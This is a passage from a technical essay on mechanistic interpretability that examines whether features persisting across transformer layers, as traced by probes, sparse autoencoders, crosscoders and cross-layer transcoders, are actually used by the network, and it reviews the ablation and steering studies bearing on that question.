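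$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{n + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\rho^k}$$

independent readings would. For thirty layers this comes to about 2.4.

Even those 2.4 readings share any flaw in the data. If the French texts in a training set are also shorter than the English ones, a probe may detect length instead of language at every layer, and probing more layers won't expose the mistake. Even independent detections would support only the claim that the feature is present, not that the network uses it. For a causal claim, a researcher needs agreement among interventions that could fail for different reasons, such as ablation, steering and patching.

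The Mars pictures also illustrate a drawback of looking for sameness. The moon Deimos moved between exposures, so the averaging removed it as noise, and the scientists could recover it only because they knew it was there. A search for directions that stay the same across layers will likewise miss any feature whose direction changes between layers.

Layers would come closer to being separate detectors if they computed the feature separately. Suppose an MLP at layer 8 writes "this text is in French" along $u$, and an attention head at layer 20 writes it along $u$ again, using spellings from other tokens. Copying can't explain why the two agree. A researcher can test for this by measuring each layer's own contribution, $u \cdot F_\ell(h_\ell)$, and then repeating the measurement with $u$ removed from the layer's input. If the layer still writes the feature, it has another source for it. If the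 contribution disappears, the layer was only strengthening the feature already in the residual stream rather than detecting it again from the text. This result still shows that the layer responds to $u$, which a high cosine between layers does not.

The weights of real models suggest that this kind of strengthening is common. In most current models, each MLP neuron has two input vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$. For a normalised stream $x$, it adds

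$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

to the stream, where Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared these vectors in 12 models, counting two as aligned if their cosine was above 0.5 in magnitude. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half did. More than 80% of those neurons were of a type that strengthens its input direction when a second, gating direction is also present. The same type dominated the early-middle layers of all 12 models.

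This is a good general reason to think stability in those layers is more than inertia. It doesn't show that the network uses any particular feature, since a direction can pass through the same layers without any of these neurons responding to it. A cosine of 0.5 also allows an angle of 60 degrees, and Gerstner and Schütze found that the neurons typically add something related to what they read, such as "Dublin" after reading "Ireland". They classified the neurons from the weights alone and left ablations to future work.

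### Limited room in the stream

A network has far more components writing to the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 36,864 MLP neurons and a 768-dimensional stream. If space is scarce, removing information the network no longer uses would improve its performance, so the information that remains is more likely to be still in use.

Persistence is stronger evidence that a feature is in use when the network erases inert features more thoroughly. Suppose that 95% of the features still in use survive some stretch of layers, and that the network erases a fraction $e$ of the inert ones and leaves the rest. The likelihood ratio from the first section is then $0.95/(1-e)$, which is 1.06 if the network erases a tenth of the inert features, 1.9 if it erases half, and 9.5 if it erases nine tenths.

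Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To track how much of a component's output $b$ remained in the stream $a$, they computed

$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer's attention heads ran, and then fell to 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first head's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. Janiak and colleagues then hid that output from the values the six heads copy, and the ratio stayed at 0.91. The heads were evidently responding to the earlier output and cancelling it.

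They also found that erasure can make a component look more influential than it is. *Direct logit attribution* multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, as if that output lasted to the end of the network. By this measure, the erased head favoured "bottom" over "top" when a prompt about a cupboard ended with "either on the top or on the". But the head's score stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so the apparent preference did not come from the prompt.

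Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied one head in one model. Evidence from weights covers many more components but is less direct. In the 12 models Gerstner and Schütze studied, neurons that read one direction and write against it were mostly in the last few layers. Some models also had many neurons in the middle-to-late layers that do this only when a second, gating direction is present. In GPT-2, by contrast, most such neurons are in earlier layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that almost all of the most frequently active neurons have input and output weights in nearly opposite directions, although the cosines seldom fall below about −0.8. At that cosine, the part of the output vector perpendicular to the input direction is 0.6 times the vector's length, so the neuron also writes something new as it subtracts. Neither analysis measures how much of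 a particular feature such neurons remove from the stream on real text.

If the pattern in newer models reflects erasure, a feature's survival through the early-middle layers is weak evidence that the network still needs it. Survival through the last few layers would be stronger evidence.

Small networks can also carry information that they no longer need. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examined 17 two-layer transformers that sort lists. In every model, deleting the first attention layer's output from the residual stream after the first MLP had read it left at least 98.5% of predictions unchanged. The result would be the same if a later component normally cancelled that output, because after the deletion the component would have nothing to cancel.

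A second, more informative test let the whole network run, then subtracted the first MLP's output from the final state only. In 12 of the 17 models, at least 91% of predictions stayed the same, so the final readout barely used that output even though it was still part of the sum. In the other five, only 2% to 47% of predictions stayed the same. How much the final readout depends on the same component's output can therefore differ greatly between networks with the same task and design.

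Erasure can remove features that the network has used and finished with, like $v$ in the earlier toy network, but not features the network never used. A component has to read a value that changes from text to text in order to cancel it, so the direction $u$ in the same network, which no layer reads, would survive any amount of clearing. For directions like $u$, $e$ is 0 and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.95, slightly below 1.

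### Alignment that grows in training

Similarity that comes from the architecture alone should appear in untrained networks too, so similarity that appears only with training needs another explanation. Aubry, Meng and colleagues found similarity of this second kind in a collection of more than 30 language models (*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, 2024). They left out the skip connection and measured how each layer's update responds to small changes in its input. The matrix of these responses is the *Jacobian*, $J_\ell = \partial F_\ell / \partial h_\ell$. Its singular value decomposition, $J_\ell = U_\ell S_\ell V_\ell^\top$, gives the input directions the layer responds to (the columns of $V_\ell$), the output directions it responds in (the columns of $U_\ell$), and the strength of each response (the diagonal of $S_\ell$).

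Two layers are *coupled* if their strongest responses involve the same directions. For layers $\ell$ and $m$ and the $K$ strongest responses, the score is

$$c_K = 1 - \frac{\left\| U_{m,K}^\top J_\ell V_{m,K} - S_{\ell,K} \right\|_F}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_{\ell,i}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 when the directions taken from layer $m$ exactly reproduce the strongest responses of layer $\ell$.

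Untrained models had no such coupling between layers. In two Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between adjacent layers. Across language models, average coupling accounted for 80% of the variance in benchmark scores and correlated with them more strongly than parameter count, depth or width did. Aubry and colleagues also trained three image transformers, in which coupling accounted for 93% of the variance in test accuracy.

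Copying alone can't produce this result, because the measure excludes the skip connection and the untrained models had the same architecture. Training evidently leads successive layers to respond to and write along similar directions. The link with performance is weaker evidence. The image result comes from pooled checkpoints of the same training runs, where almost anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. In language models, more or better training may raise both coupling and scores without one causing the other.

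Coupling is a property of whole layers, so it leaves open whether a given feature is among the directions that they share. A researcher could find out by checking how much of the feature's direction lies in the span of $V_{\ell,K}$ at each layer. Aubry and colleagues did not test named features, but an idealised case in their paper suggests what to look for. If every layer has the same singular vectors, with $U = V$, and the same singular values, the stream after $\ell$ layers is

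$$x^\ell = \sum_j (1 + s_j)^\ell\, (u_j \cdot x^0)\, u_j.$$

A direction with $s_j = 0.1$ grows 6.7-fold over 20 layers, while one with $s_j = 0$ keeps its original strength because no layer responds to it. Both have a cosine of 1 from the first layer to the last, so they differ only in strength.

### Interventions on persistent features

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, in the OLMo family of open models. It used 40 pairs of sentences for each kind, with one moral and one neutral sentence in each pair. In the model with about 1 billion parameters, probes had near-perfect accuracy at all 16 layers. Their average accuracy at the start of training was 0.51, no better than chance, so the concerns became readable through training, not because of the architecture.

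At least one stable measurement in the study did not result from training. The six probe directions spanned five effective dimensions at every layer, but they also did so before training, and six random vectors would too.

In OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction for one kind of concern at a single layer and compared the effect on prompts about that concern with the effect on prompts about the others. The difference, called specificity, went from −0.12 at layer 4 to −0.32 at layer 14. A negative value means more damage to the matching prompts. Adding a direction had the opposite effect, with specificity rising from 0.08 at a strength of 1 to 3.59 at a strength of 20. The effect grew 45-fold while the strength grew twentyfold, so the largest additions may work differently from ordinary variation. Reblitz-Richardson describes a strength of 20 as outside the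 normal range.

Reblitz-Richardson notes that ablation had its strongest effect where the directions were most stable. But "stable" here means a direction changes little when a researcher resamples the training sentences, not that it stays the same from layer to layer. In the smaller model, this kind of stability increased with depth. All six directions fell short of the threshold in the first three layers, and nearly all passed it from layer 6 on. If the larger model is similar, stability and causal effect may simply both grow with depth.

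The paper calls these checks preliminary because they include no random directions for comparison. Specificity provides some protection, since a random direction should damage all the groups of prompts about equally and so score near zero on average. But with only 48 prompts, chance alone could move the score, and without random directions we can't tell by how much. A harder test would use a direction for some non-moral property that also distinguishes the groups of prompts.

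*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studies a behaviour it calls derailing. It took a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and removed it at every layer, since later layers might otherwise add it back. This removed most of the behaviour, leaving 9 derailed responses in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other. As a control, it removed a random direction, which changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in the first half and 44 of 50 in the second but preserved the behaviour.

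This is much better evidence that the network uses the direction. However, a random direction is a lenient control, because the residual stream usually has only a small component along it. Removing the direction at every layer also shows only that it matters at some layer, so it could be causal at layer 40 but just a leftover at layer 70.

Researchers can test where a direction matters by intervening at different depths. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) took a direction for a style of moral reasoning from layer 10 of a 28-layer Qwen model and added it separately at each of layers 6 to 15. It concludes that the steering effect belongs to a ten-layer region rather than a single layer. Both the vector and its effect are stable here, which comes closer to showing that the network uses the feature than high cosine similarity alone.

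But the independence condition also applies to interventions. A vector added at layer 6 is still in the residual stream at layer 15, so if the components that respond to it come after layer 15, all ten experiments tested the same components. Adding the vector just before one layer and subtracting it just after would confine the test to that layer. The sweep also stopped at layer 15, where the direction no longer separated the two styles well. Steering at later layers could have shown whether they still respond to the direction despite this.

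Carry-over creates a similar difficulty in the study that followed effects across the most layers. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Using data from 200 cells, the study ablated 30 SAE features at each of four layers and recorded how the SAE features at all later layers changed. It counted an effect if it was larger than half a standard deviation and consistent across cells.

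Ablating a feature at layer 0 changed an average of about 200 to 215 features at each of the next five layers and still changed 58 of the 4,608 features at layer 17. Kendiukhov infers that the entire network depends on information from the early layers.

The ablation caused these effects, but they don't establish that any layer in between used the feature. Ablation removes a vector from the stream, and because of carry-over, the vector is still missing 17 layers later. An SAE feature that reads a similar direction at layer 17 will then be weaker even if no layer has responded to the change. About 80% of the effects were decreases, as we would expect from carry-over. Carry-over could also explain why ablating a DNA-metabolism feature at layer 5 weakened DNA-metabolism features at layers 6 and 10, which the paper describes as self-reinforcement.

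A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding the missing vector back just before each measurement, so that the measurement captured only the layers' responses. Even without this test, links between features with different meanings are harder to explain by copying. For example, ablating a DNA-repair feature at layer 0 strongly weakened a layer 6 feature for the kinetochore, a structure cells use to separate chromosomes. Effects on the model's output would be better evidence, and Kendiukhov cites earlier work in which ablating single features had specific effects on Geneformer's predictions.

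## Matching features between layers with sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually train a separate SAE at each layer, and each SAE lists its directions in an arbitrary order, so entry 500 at layer 8 has no connection with entry 500 at layer 9. Different rules for matching the entries give quite different estimates of how many layers features last.

### Pairing features by direction

An SAE first computes a strength for each dictionary entry and then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

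$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder directions. The simplest matching rule takes the direction $d_i^{A}$ of an entry at layer $A$ and picks the entry at layer $B$ with the highest cosine:

$$j = \arg\max_k \; d_i^{A} \cdot d_k^{B}$$

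Under this rule, several entries at one layer can match the same entry at the next. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, required a one-to-one pairing instead. Their method, SAE Match, searches for the reordering $\pi$ of the second dictionary that brings the two dictionaries closest together overall:

$$\pi = \arg\min_\pi \sum_i \left\| d_i^{A} - d_{\pi(i)}^{B} \right\|^2$$

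The full method compares encoder weights as well, though decoder weights alone did about as well.

The two rules can produce different matches. Suppose entry $A_1$ has a cosine of 0.9 with $B_1$ and 0.8 with $B_2$, while $A_2$ has a cosine of 0.85 with $B_1$ and 0.1 with $B_2$. The first rule matches both to $B_1$. SAE Match pairs $A_1$ with $B_2$ and $A_2$ with $B_1$, because those cosines add up to 1.65, against 1.0 for the other pairing. A one-to-one rule also gives every entry a partner, including entries with no real counterpart, so only the closeness of a match, not its existence, is evidence of persistence.

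SAE Match also accounts for scale. In the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used, an entry counts as active only when its strength exceeds its threshold $\theta$, and these thresholds rise with depth as the vectors in the stream grow longer. SAE Match multiplies each decoder direction by its threshold and divides the encoder weights by it, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Two entries with identical directions but thresholds of 1 and 3 are then 2 apart instead of 0. This "folding" improved the matches.

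The method was tested on Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google, with another language model judging whether the descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. When matching started from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity of meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning.

That early failure may have more to do with the dictionaries than with the model. The SAEs used an average of 141 active entries at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, so one dictionary could easily have represented a feature with a single entry while the next spread it over several. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs whose numbers of active entries were more similar across layers, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations much better. A researcher who relied on the first set would have underestimated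 how stable the features were.

They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the stream before the layer, relabelled the active features as their matches in the next dictionary, and decoded the result as if the layer had run. From layer 10 onward, this reduced the model's performance only slightly. The natural baseline is a plain copy, in which the first SAE reconstructs the stream before the layer and passes it on unchanged. Matching recovered the next activation less well than this copy in the early layers and about as well in later ones. In a more detailed test at layers 20 and 21, matching raised the model's loss more than the copy did. The experiment shows that one layer changes the stream only a little, which we would expect from carry-over, and gives no evidence that the matched features do anything.

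The features that match most closely are consistent with this reading. In GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues found that the most persistent pairs were overwhelmingly features for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". The input embedding contains a token's identity before the first layer runs, so such a feature can reach layer 6 without any layer computing it.

### Pairing features by when they fire

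Two entries can also count as the same feature if they are active on the same text, whatever their directions. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and compared every pair of entries in adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs in all. One of their measures was the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two entries' strengths. The others count tokens. If the earlier entry fires on $N_u$ tokens, the later one on $N_d$, and both on $N_{ud}$, then

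$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{N_{ud}}{N_u + N_d - N_{ud}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{N_{ud}}{N_u}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{N_{ud}}{N_d}.$$

These last two are statistical measures, whereas Barez and colleagues use "necessity" and "sufficiency" to describe the results of interventions. The statistical measures help identify features that change between layers. If the earlier feature fires on 1,000 tokens and the later one fires only on 100 of those tokens, necessity is 1 but sufficiency is 0.1, which suggests that the later feature is a specialised version of the earlier one. Balcells and colleagues found such a case, in which a layer 2 feature for "evidence" in court cases, economics and science led to a layer 4 feature for evidence in court.

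They counted a feature as passed through a layer if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. A feature for the word "panic" met this standard at every step from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in the later layers the figure rose to 80%. Since the threshold is strict, many of the features counted as disappearing may have changed only moderately.

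A feature can also disappear from the SAE's dictionary while remaining in the residual stream. Balcells and colleagues found no evidence that the missing features were hidden in the part of the stream that the next SAE failed to reconstruct. They suggest that the features may have split or merged. If so, the original vector could still be fully present, and the next SAE could represent it as a sum of other entries. To show that a layer removed the vector, a researcher would have to project the whole stream onto the old direction.

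Firing together suggests that two features carry similar information, and a high cosine means that their vectors point in similar directions. Neither shows that the earlier feature affects the later one, so Balcells and colleagues ablated a sample of earlier features and measured the change in their later partners. The average effect rose with all four measures, most weakly with Jaccard, but they describe the relationship between correlation and causal effect as weak. Like Kendiukhov's ablations, this test doesn't distinguish between a feature being carried forward and a later layer responding to it. It can also miss real effects when two earlier features can each trigger the same later one.

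### Tracing a feature to its source

A feature at the end of a layer could have come from the stream that entered it, from the attention output or from the MLP output. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used a separate SAE for each. For a feature with decoder direction $d$ at the end of a layer, they compute its best match in each of the three dictionaries:

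$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{\text{previous stream}, \text{attention}, \text{MLP}\}$$

They interpret the scores as follows, with thresholds for "high" and "low" that depend on the layer.

| Match in previous stream | Match in MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Already present, then processed by this layer |
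| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Not explained by cosine |

Linking these matches layer by layer gives a *flow graph*, which shows where a feature first appears and what happens to it afterwards. The difference between the first two rows is especially useful for judging whether a feature is causally real. A feature in the first row persists without a visible contribution from the layer, while one in the second row has a component writing along its direction, like the strengthening neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found.

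Laptev and colleagues grouped active features in Gemma 2 2B by which of each feature's matches were also active on the same token. Up to about layer 5, the origins of many features were unclear. From about layer 16, a growing share had an active match only in the previous layer's residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. Copying can therefore explain more of the long-lived features in late layers.

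They then switched off the matched predecessors. If a predecessor had strength $a$ and direction $v$, they replaced the activation $h$ at that point with $h - av$ and ran the rest of the layer. They did this at layers 6, 12 and 18, on five random tokens from each of 35 texts, and recorded how often the target feature switched off. They also measured how much it weakened, as $1 - z_{\text{new}}/z_{\text{old}}$, where $z_{\text{old}}$ and $z_{\text{new}}$ are its strengths before and after the change.

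Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random choice from the five closest, so the cosine ranking is informative. Predecessors in the previous stream had the most influence. Removing a predecessor weakened the target more when no others were active, which suggests that other active predecessors partly compensate for the loss. Scaling predecessors down gradually weakened the target nonlinearly, which was taken as a sign of alternative pathways.

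For features in the first row of the table, though, carry-over almost guarantees success. The experiment confirms that the earlier and later entries read much the same part of the stream, but it doesn't show that the network uses that part.

The change in the model's loss is more informative, because the loss depends on the output. The loss rose more when Laptev and colleagues removed the predecessors of features that came from both the previous stream and the MLP than when they removed those of features that came from the stream alone. This is some evidence that features a layer processes matter more than features it passes on. However, they removed all the available predecessors at once, which meant at least two vectors for the first group and one for the second. The larger increase in loss may simply reflect the larger disturbance, and a comparison with random vectors of equal size would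 help to separate the two explanations.

In a further experiment, they used flow graphs to suppress the topic of advanced physics in text the model wrote. Intervening on related features at several layers worked better than intervening only on the starting features. This shows that the graphs can find features that affect output, but the related features had different origins, so the experiment doesn't show whether the persistent ones were responsible.

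### One dictionary for every layer

Training one SAE on all the layers removes the need for matching, because entry 500, for example, is then the same direction in every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* for several small language models, mainly from the Pythia family, treating the residual stream at each layer as a separate training example. Because the stream preserves information, they expected an entry to switch on at some layer for a given token and stay on in later layers.

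To test this, they treated an entry's activity on a token as a probability distribution over layers. If $a_j(t,\ell)$ is the strength of entry $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{a_j(t, \ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} a_j(t, \ell')}.$$

The variance of $L$ is 0 if the entry is active at only one layer, and grows as its activity spreads out. They compared $v_{j,t}$, the variance for entry $j$ on a single token $t$, with $v_j$, the variance for the same entry over all its tokens:

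$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{mean of } v_{j,t}}{\text{mean of } v_j}$$

An entry that is equally active at layers 3 to 9 on every token has a layer variance of 4, both on a single token and over all tokens, so the ratio of single-token to overall variance is 1. Another entry might fire only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. Its variance is 0 on any single token and 9 over all tokens, so its ratio is 0. In a plot that pools all the tokens, both entries would appear to persist across layers.

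The real entries were much more like the second. Over many tokens, the variance for a single entry was 54% to 88% of the variance for all entries, so most entries were active at a wide range of layers. But for a single token, the ratio was only about 1% to 10%, because an entry was often active at just one layer, and that layer depended on the token.

Pooling evidence across many tokens can overstate how stable a feature is on any one of them. A feature that appears at every layer in a large sample of text may rarely persist from one layer to the next on the same token. The pooled result still means that the network uses similar directions at different depths, but copying a vector forward would not produce this pattern by itself.

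A vector may persist across layers even if its SAE entry is active at only one. The SAE keeps only the 32 largest entries for each activation, so an entry can drop out because others are now larger. Lawson and colleagues also standardise each activation before encoding it, so an entry can drop out when the residual stream grows and the vector becomes a smaller part of it, even if no layer erases the vector.

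In larger models, adjacent streams were also more similar and entries were active at more layers, which suggests that the architecture accounts for some of the persistence. Lawson and colleagues then translated each layer's activations into the last layer's coordinates before encoding them, expecting features to spread over more layers. The spread did increase for single tokens, but the share of variance pooled over tokens fell to between 37% and 41%, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

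*Crosscoders* are another kind of shared dictionary. Each entry has one strength per token but a separate decoder vector for every layer, so it looks like a cross-layer feature by design. *fmxcoders* (2026) argues that standard crosscoders mostly learn features that belong to particular layers. By a measure the paper introduces, only one or two layers on average effectively determine whether an entry is active, even though its decoder vectors have similar lengths at all layers. Judging persistence from the decoder vectors would therefore greatly overestimate it. The proposed fix includes a more constrained set of weights and hiding random layers during training, which makes it harder for an entry to depend on just one layer. Together, these changes raised the average score for reading properties from the entries by 10 to 30 points in four models.

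### Whether a high cosine identifies causal transitions

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) asked whether decoder cosines can identify the features that cause others to appear. They studied triples of a *state* feature $s$ in the stream before a layer, an *update* feature $u$ in that layer's MLP output, and a *target* feature $t$ in the stream after the layer. For their main experiment, they trained three SAEs with 33,024 entries each on the step from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

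They first looked for targets that were stronger when $s$ and $u$ occurred together than their separate effects would predict. With $z_t$ for the target's strength, the score is

$$I = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\operatorname{std}(z_t)}.$$

For example, suppose a target's average strength is 1 overall, 2 when $s$ is active and 2 when $u$ is active. If the two effects were additive, its average strength with both active would be 3. If it is actually 8, the numerator is 5. A run over 20 million tokens produced about 199 million candidate triples, which filtering reduced to 262,735.

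Next came the ablation. On tokens where both $s$ and $u$ were active, Droste and colleagues subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP output, encoded the altered stream again, and measured the change in the target:

$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde z_t \mid s,u]}{\operatorname{std}(z_t)}$$

Here $\tilde z_t$ is the target's strength after the ablation. An effect counted as strong if $A$ was at least 2 in magnitude. A smaller check on Gemma-3-4B covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

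| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

One cosine compares the target's decoder direction with the state feature's, and the other compares it with the update feature's. In Pythia, a search for pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 would have missed 88.0% of the strong effects. The Gemma figure supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Because it covers only the top of the ranking, we can't use it to estimate what share of all strong effects in that model a cosine search would miss.

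A high update–target cosine, however, was a good predictor of strong effects. Of the 3,211 Pythia triples where it was at least 0.7, 70.2% had strong effects, compared with 14.5% of all triples. A cosine that high occurred in 5.9% of strong triples and 0.43% of weak ones, a likelihood ratio of about 14. A low cosine is almost no evidence either way, since 94% of strong triples also have one.

The state–target cosine, which corresponds to persistence, was much worse at identifying strong effects than the update–target cosine. In Gemma, the 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the strong effects that Droste and colleagues had found, compared with 13.8% for the 30,000 with the highest state–target cosines. If both lists came from the same 231,198 triples, a random list of that length would have included about 13%.

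The experiment tests whether a high cosine identifies transitions in which an update changes a target. It removes the update and not the persistent state feature, so it is still not evidence that persistent features are inert. The filtering also favours triples in which the MLP changed the target and scores the rest zero, so the sample would exclude a feature that passed through the layer untouched. Whether such a feature affects the output depends on whether later layers use it.

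The main result is also causal only in a limited sense, because no part of the model runs between the ablation and the measurement. Droste and colleagues subtract a vector from a sum and apply the SAE's encoder to the result, so a strong effect shows that the encoder responds to that vector. An entry's encoder weights can point in a different direction from its decoder vector, so a large effect can occur alongside a low decoder cosine even if the state feature plays no part.

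The threshold may also be easy to reach. Suppose a target fires on one token in 1,000, always with a strength of 10. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32, so a fall from 10 to 9.3 would count as strong.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether the network uses the features it carries forward. Droste and colleagues ablated the state feature in each pair and measured the change in the update feature, which depends on how the layer responds. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% had strong effects, with a median of 40.6 standard deviations. State features can evidently strongly influence what the next MLP writes. But these pairs were selected because their features seemed to interact, and the paper gives no rate for random pairs and doesn't compare state features that persist with those that don't.

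### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

If carry-over is what makes dictionaries at different layers look alike, one remedy is to subtract it before training them. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose a few layers of a model and fit a linear map from each to the next. They then train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

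A regression on 500,000 tokens gives the matrix $A_m$ and the vector $c_m$, which define the map. The full activation is rebuilt by applying this map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and adding the later SAE's output.

In Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, these residualised SAEs had fewer near-duplicate directions than ordinary ones. They recovered less of the variance in the original activations (78% to 86%, against 82% to 90%). But when reconstructions replaced the activations at all four layers, the model predicted text better with residualised SAEs than with ordinary ones, as long as each SAE received activations from the unmodified model. When each SAE instead received activations altered by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better with few active entries, and residualised SAEs did better with 160 or more. In Gemma-2-9B, the increase in loss with these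 altered inputs was about half as large for residualised SAEs (0.74 to 1.09, against 1.59 to 2.37).

Poduval and colleagues conclude that the method shifts capacity from directions that only carry information forward to directions that take part in the next layer's computation. The results are consistent with this, but they don't show that the carried-over part is unnecessary, because the linear map adds it back into every reconstruction. Ordinary SAEs also usually did better on Pythia when the researchers tried to remove a misleading attribute from a classifier's input without harming the information it needed. Poduval and colleagues suggest that ablating residualised features at several layers together can also remove useful causal signal.

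Residualised SAEs could still improve the evidence from stability. If the same direction appears in the residuals at several layers, simple copying can't be the reason, because the regression has removed anything copied. A direction's absence from the residuals is harder to interpret. In the earlier toy case, a layer moved the French-or-English property from one coordinate to another. A linear map predicts that change perfectly, so the residual would not contain the property, even though the layer had changed how it was represented.

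### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

Some tools are designed to represent features that persist across layers. A *transcoder* is like an SAE, but it uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. A *cross-layer transcoder* lets a feature at one layer contribute directly to the predicted MLP outputs at all later layers. It is meant to represent a feature once when several layers strengthen it in succession, which simplifies the resulting diagrams of the computation.

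*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this design can also hide real intermediate steps. Its main example is a hand-built network with two MLP layers and four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The network decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1),$$

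where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The true computation therefore has two steps, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks it.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but when it was penalised enough for using many features, none were active at the second layer. Eight features at the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the input combinations whose answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting diagram connects the inputs straight to the answer, and the intermediate values $e$ to $h$ play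 no part in producing it. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, recovered both steps.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut. It discourages active features, but it increases less when an already active feature writes to another layer than when a separate feature does. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's output vectors. Four output vectors of length 1 then contribute 2 to the penalty if they belong to a single feature, but 4 if they belong to four separate features.

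Transcoders trained on real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the support for the model's top prediction to features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up roughly evenly with depth.

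The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer version suggested that Gemma had only memorised the text. The per-layer version included late features for lists of present-tense verbs, which had no counterpart in the cross-layer diagram. Steering these features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised.

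No one knows the true computation in Gemma, so the per-layer account could be wrong in other respects, and the hand-built network has only 16 possible inputs. But the example shows that a feature can seem to reach from the first layer to the last because the tool has left out the steps in between. A researcher can test for this by blocking the connection between two layers in the original model. Most of the behaviour should survive if the later layer only strengthens a feature that the earlier one has already written, but it should fail if the later layer needs the earlier one's result to compute something new.

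## What lens methods reveal about intermediate layers

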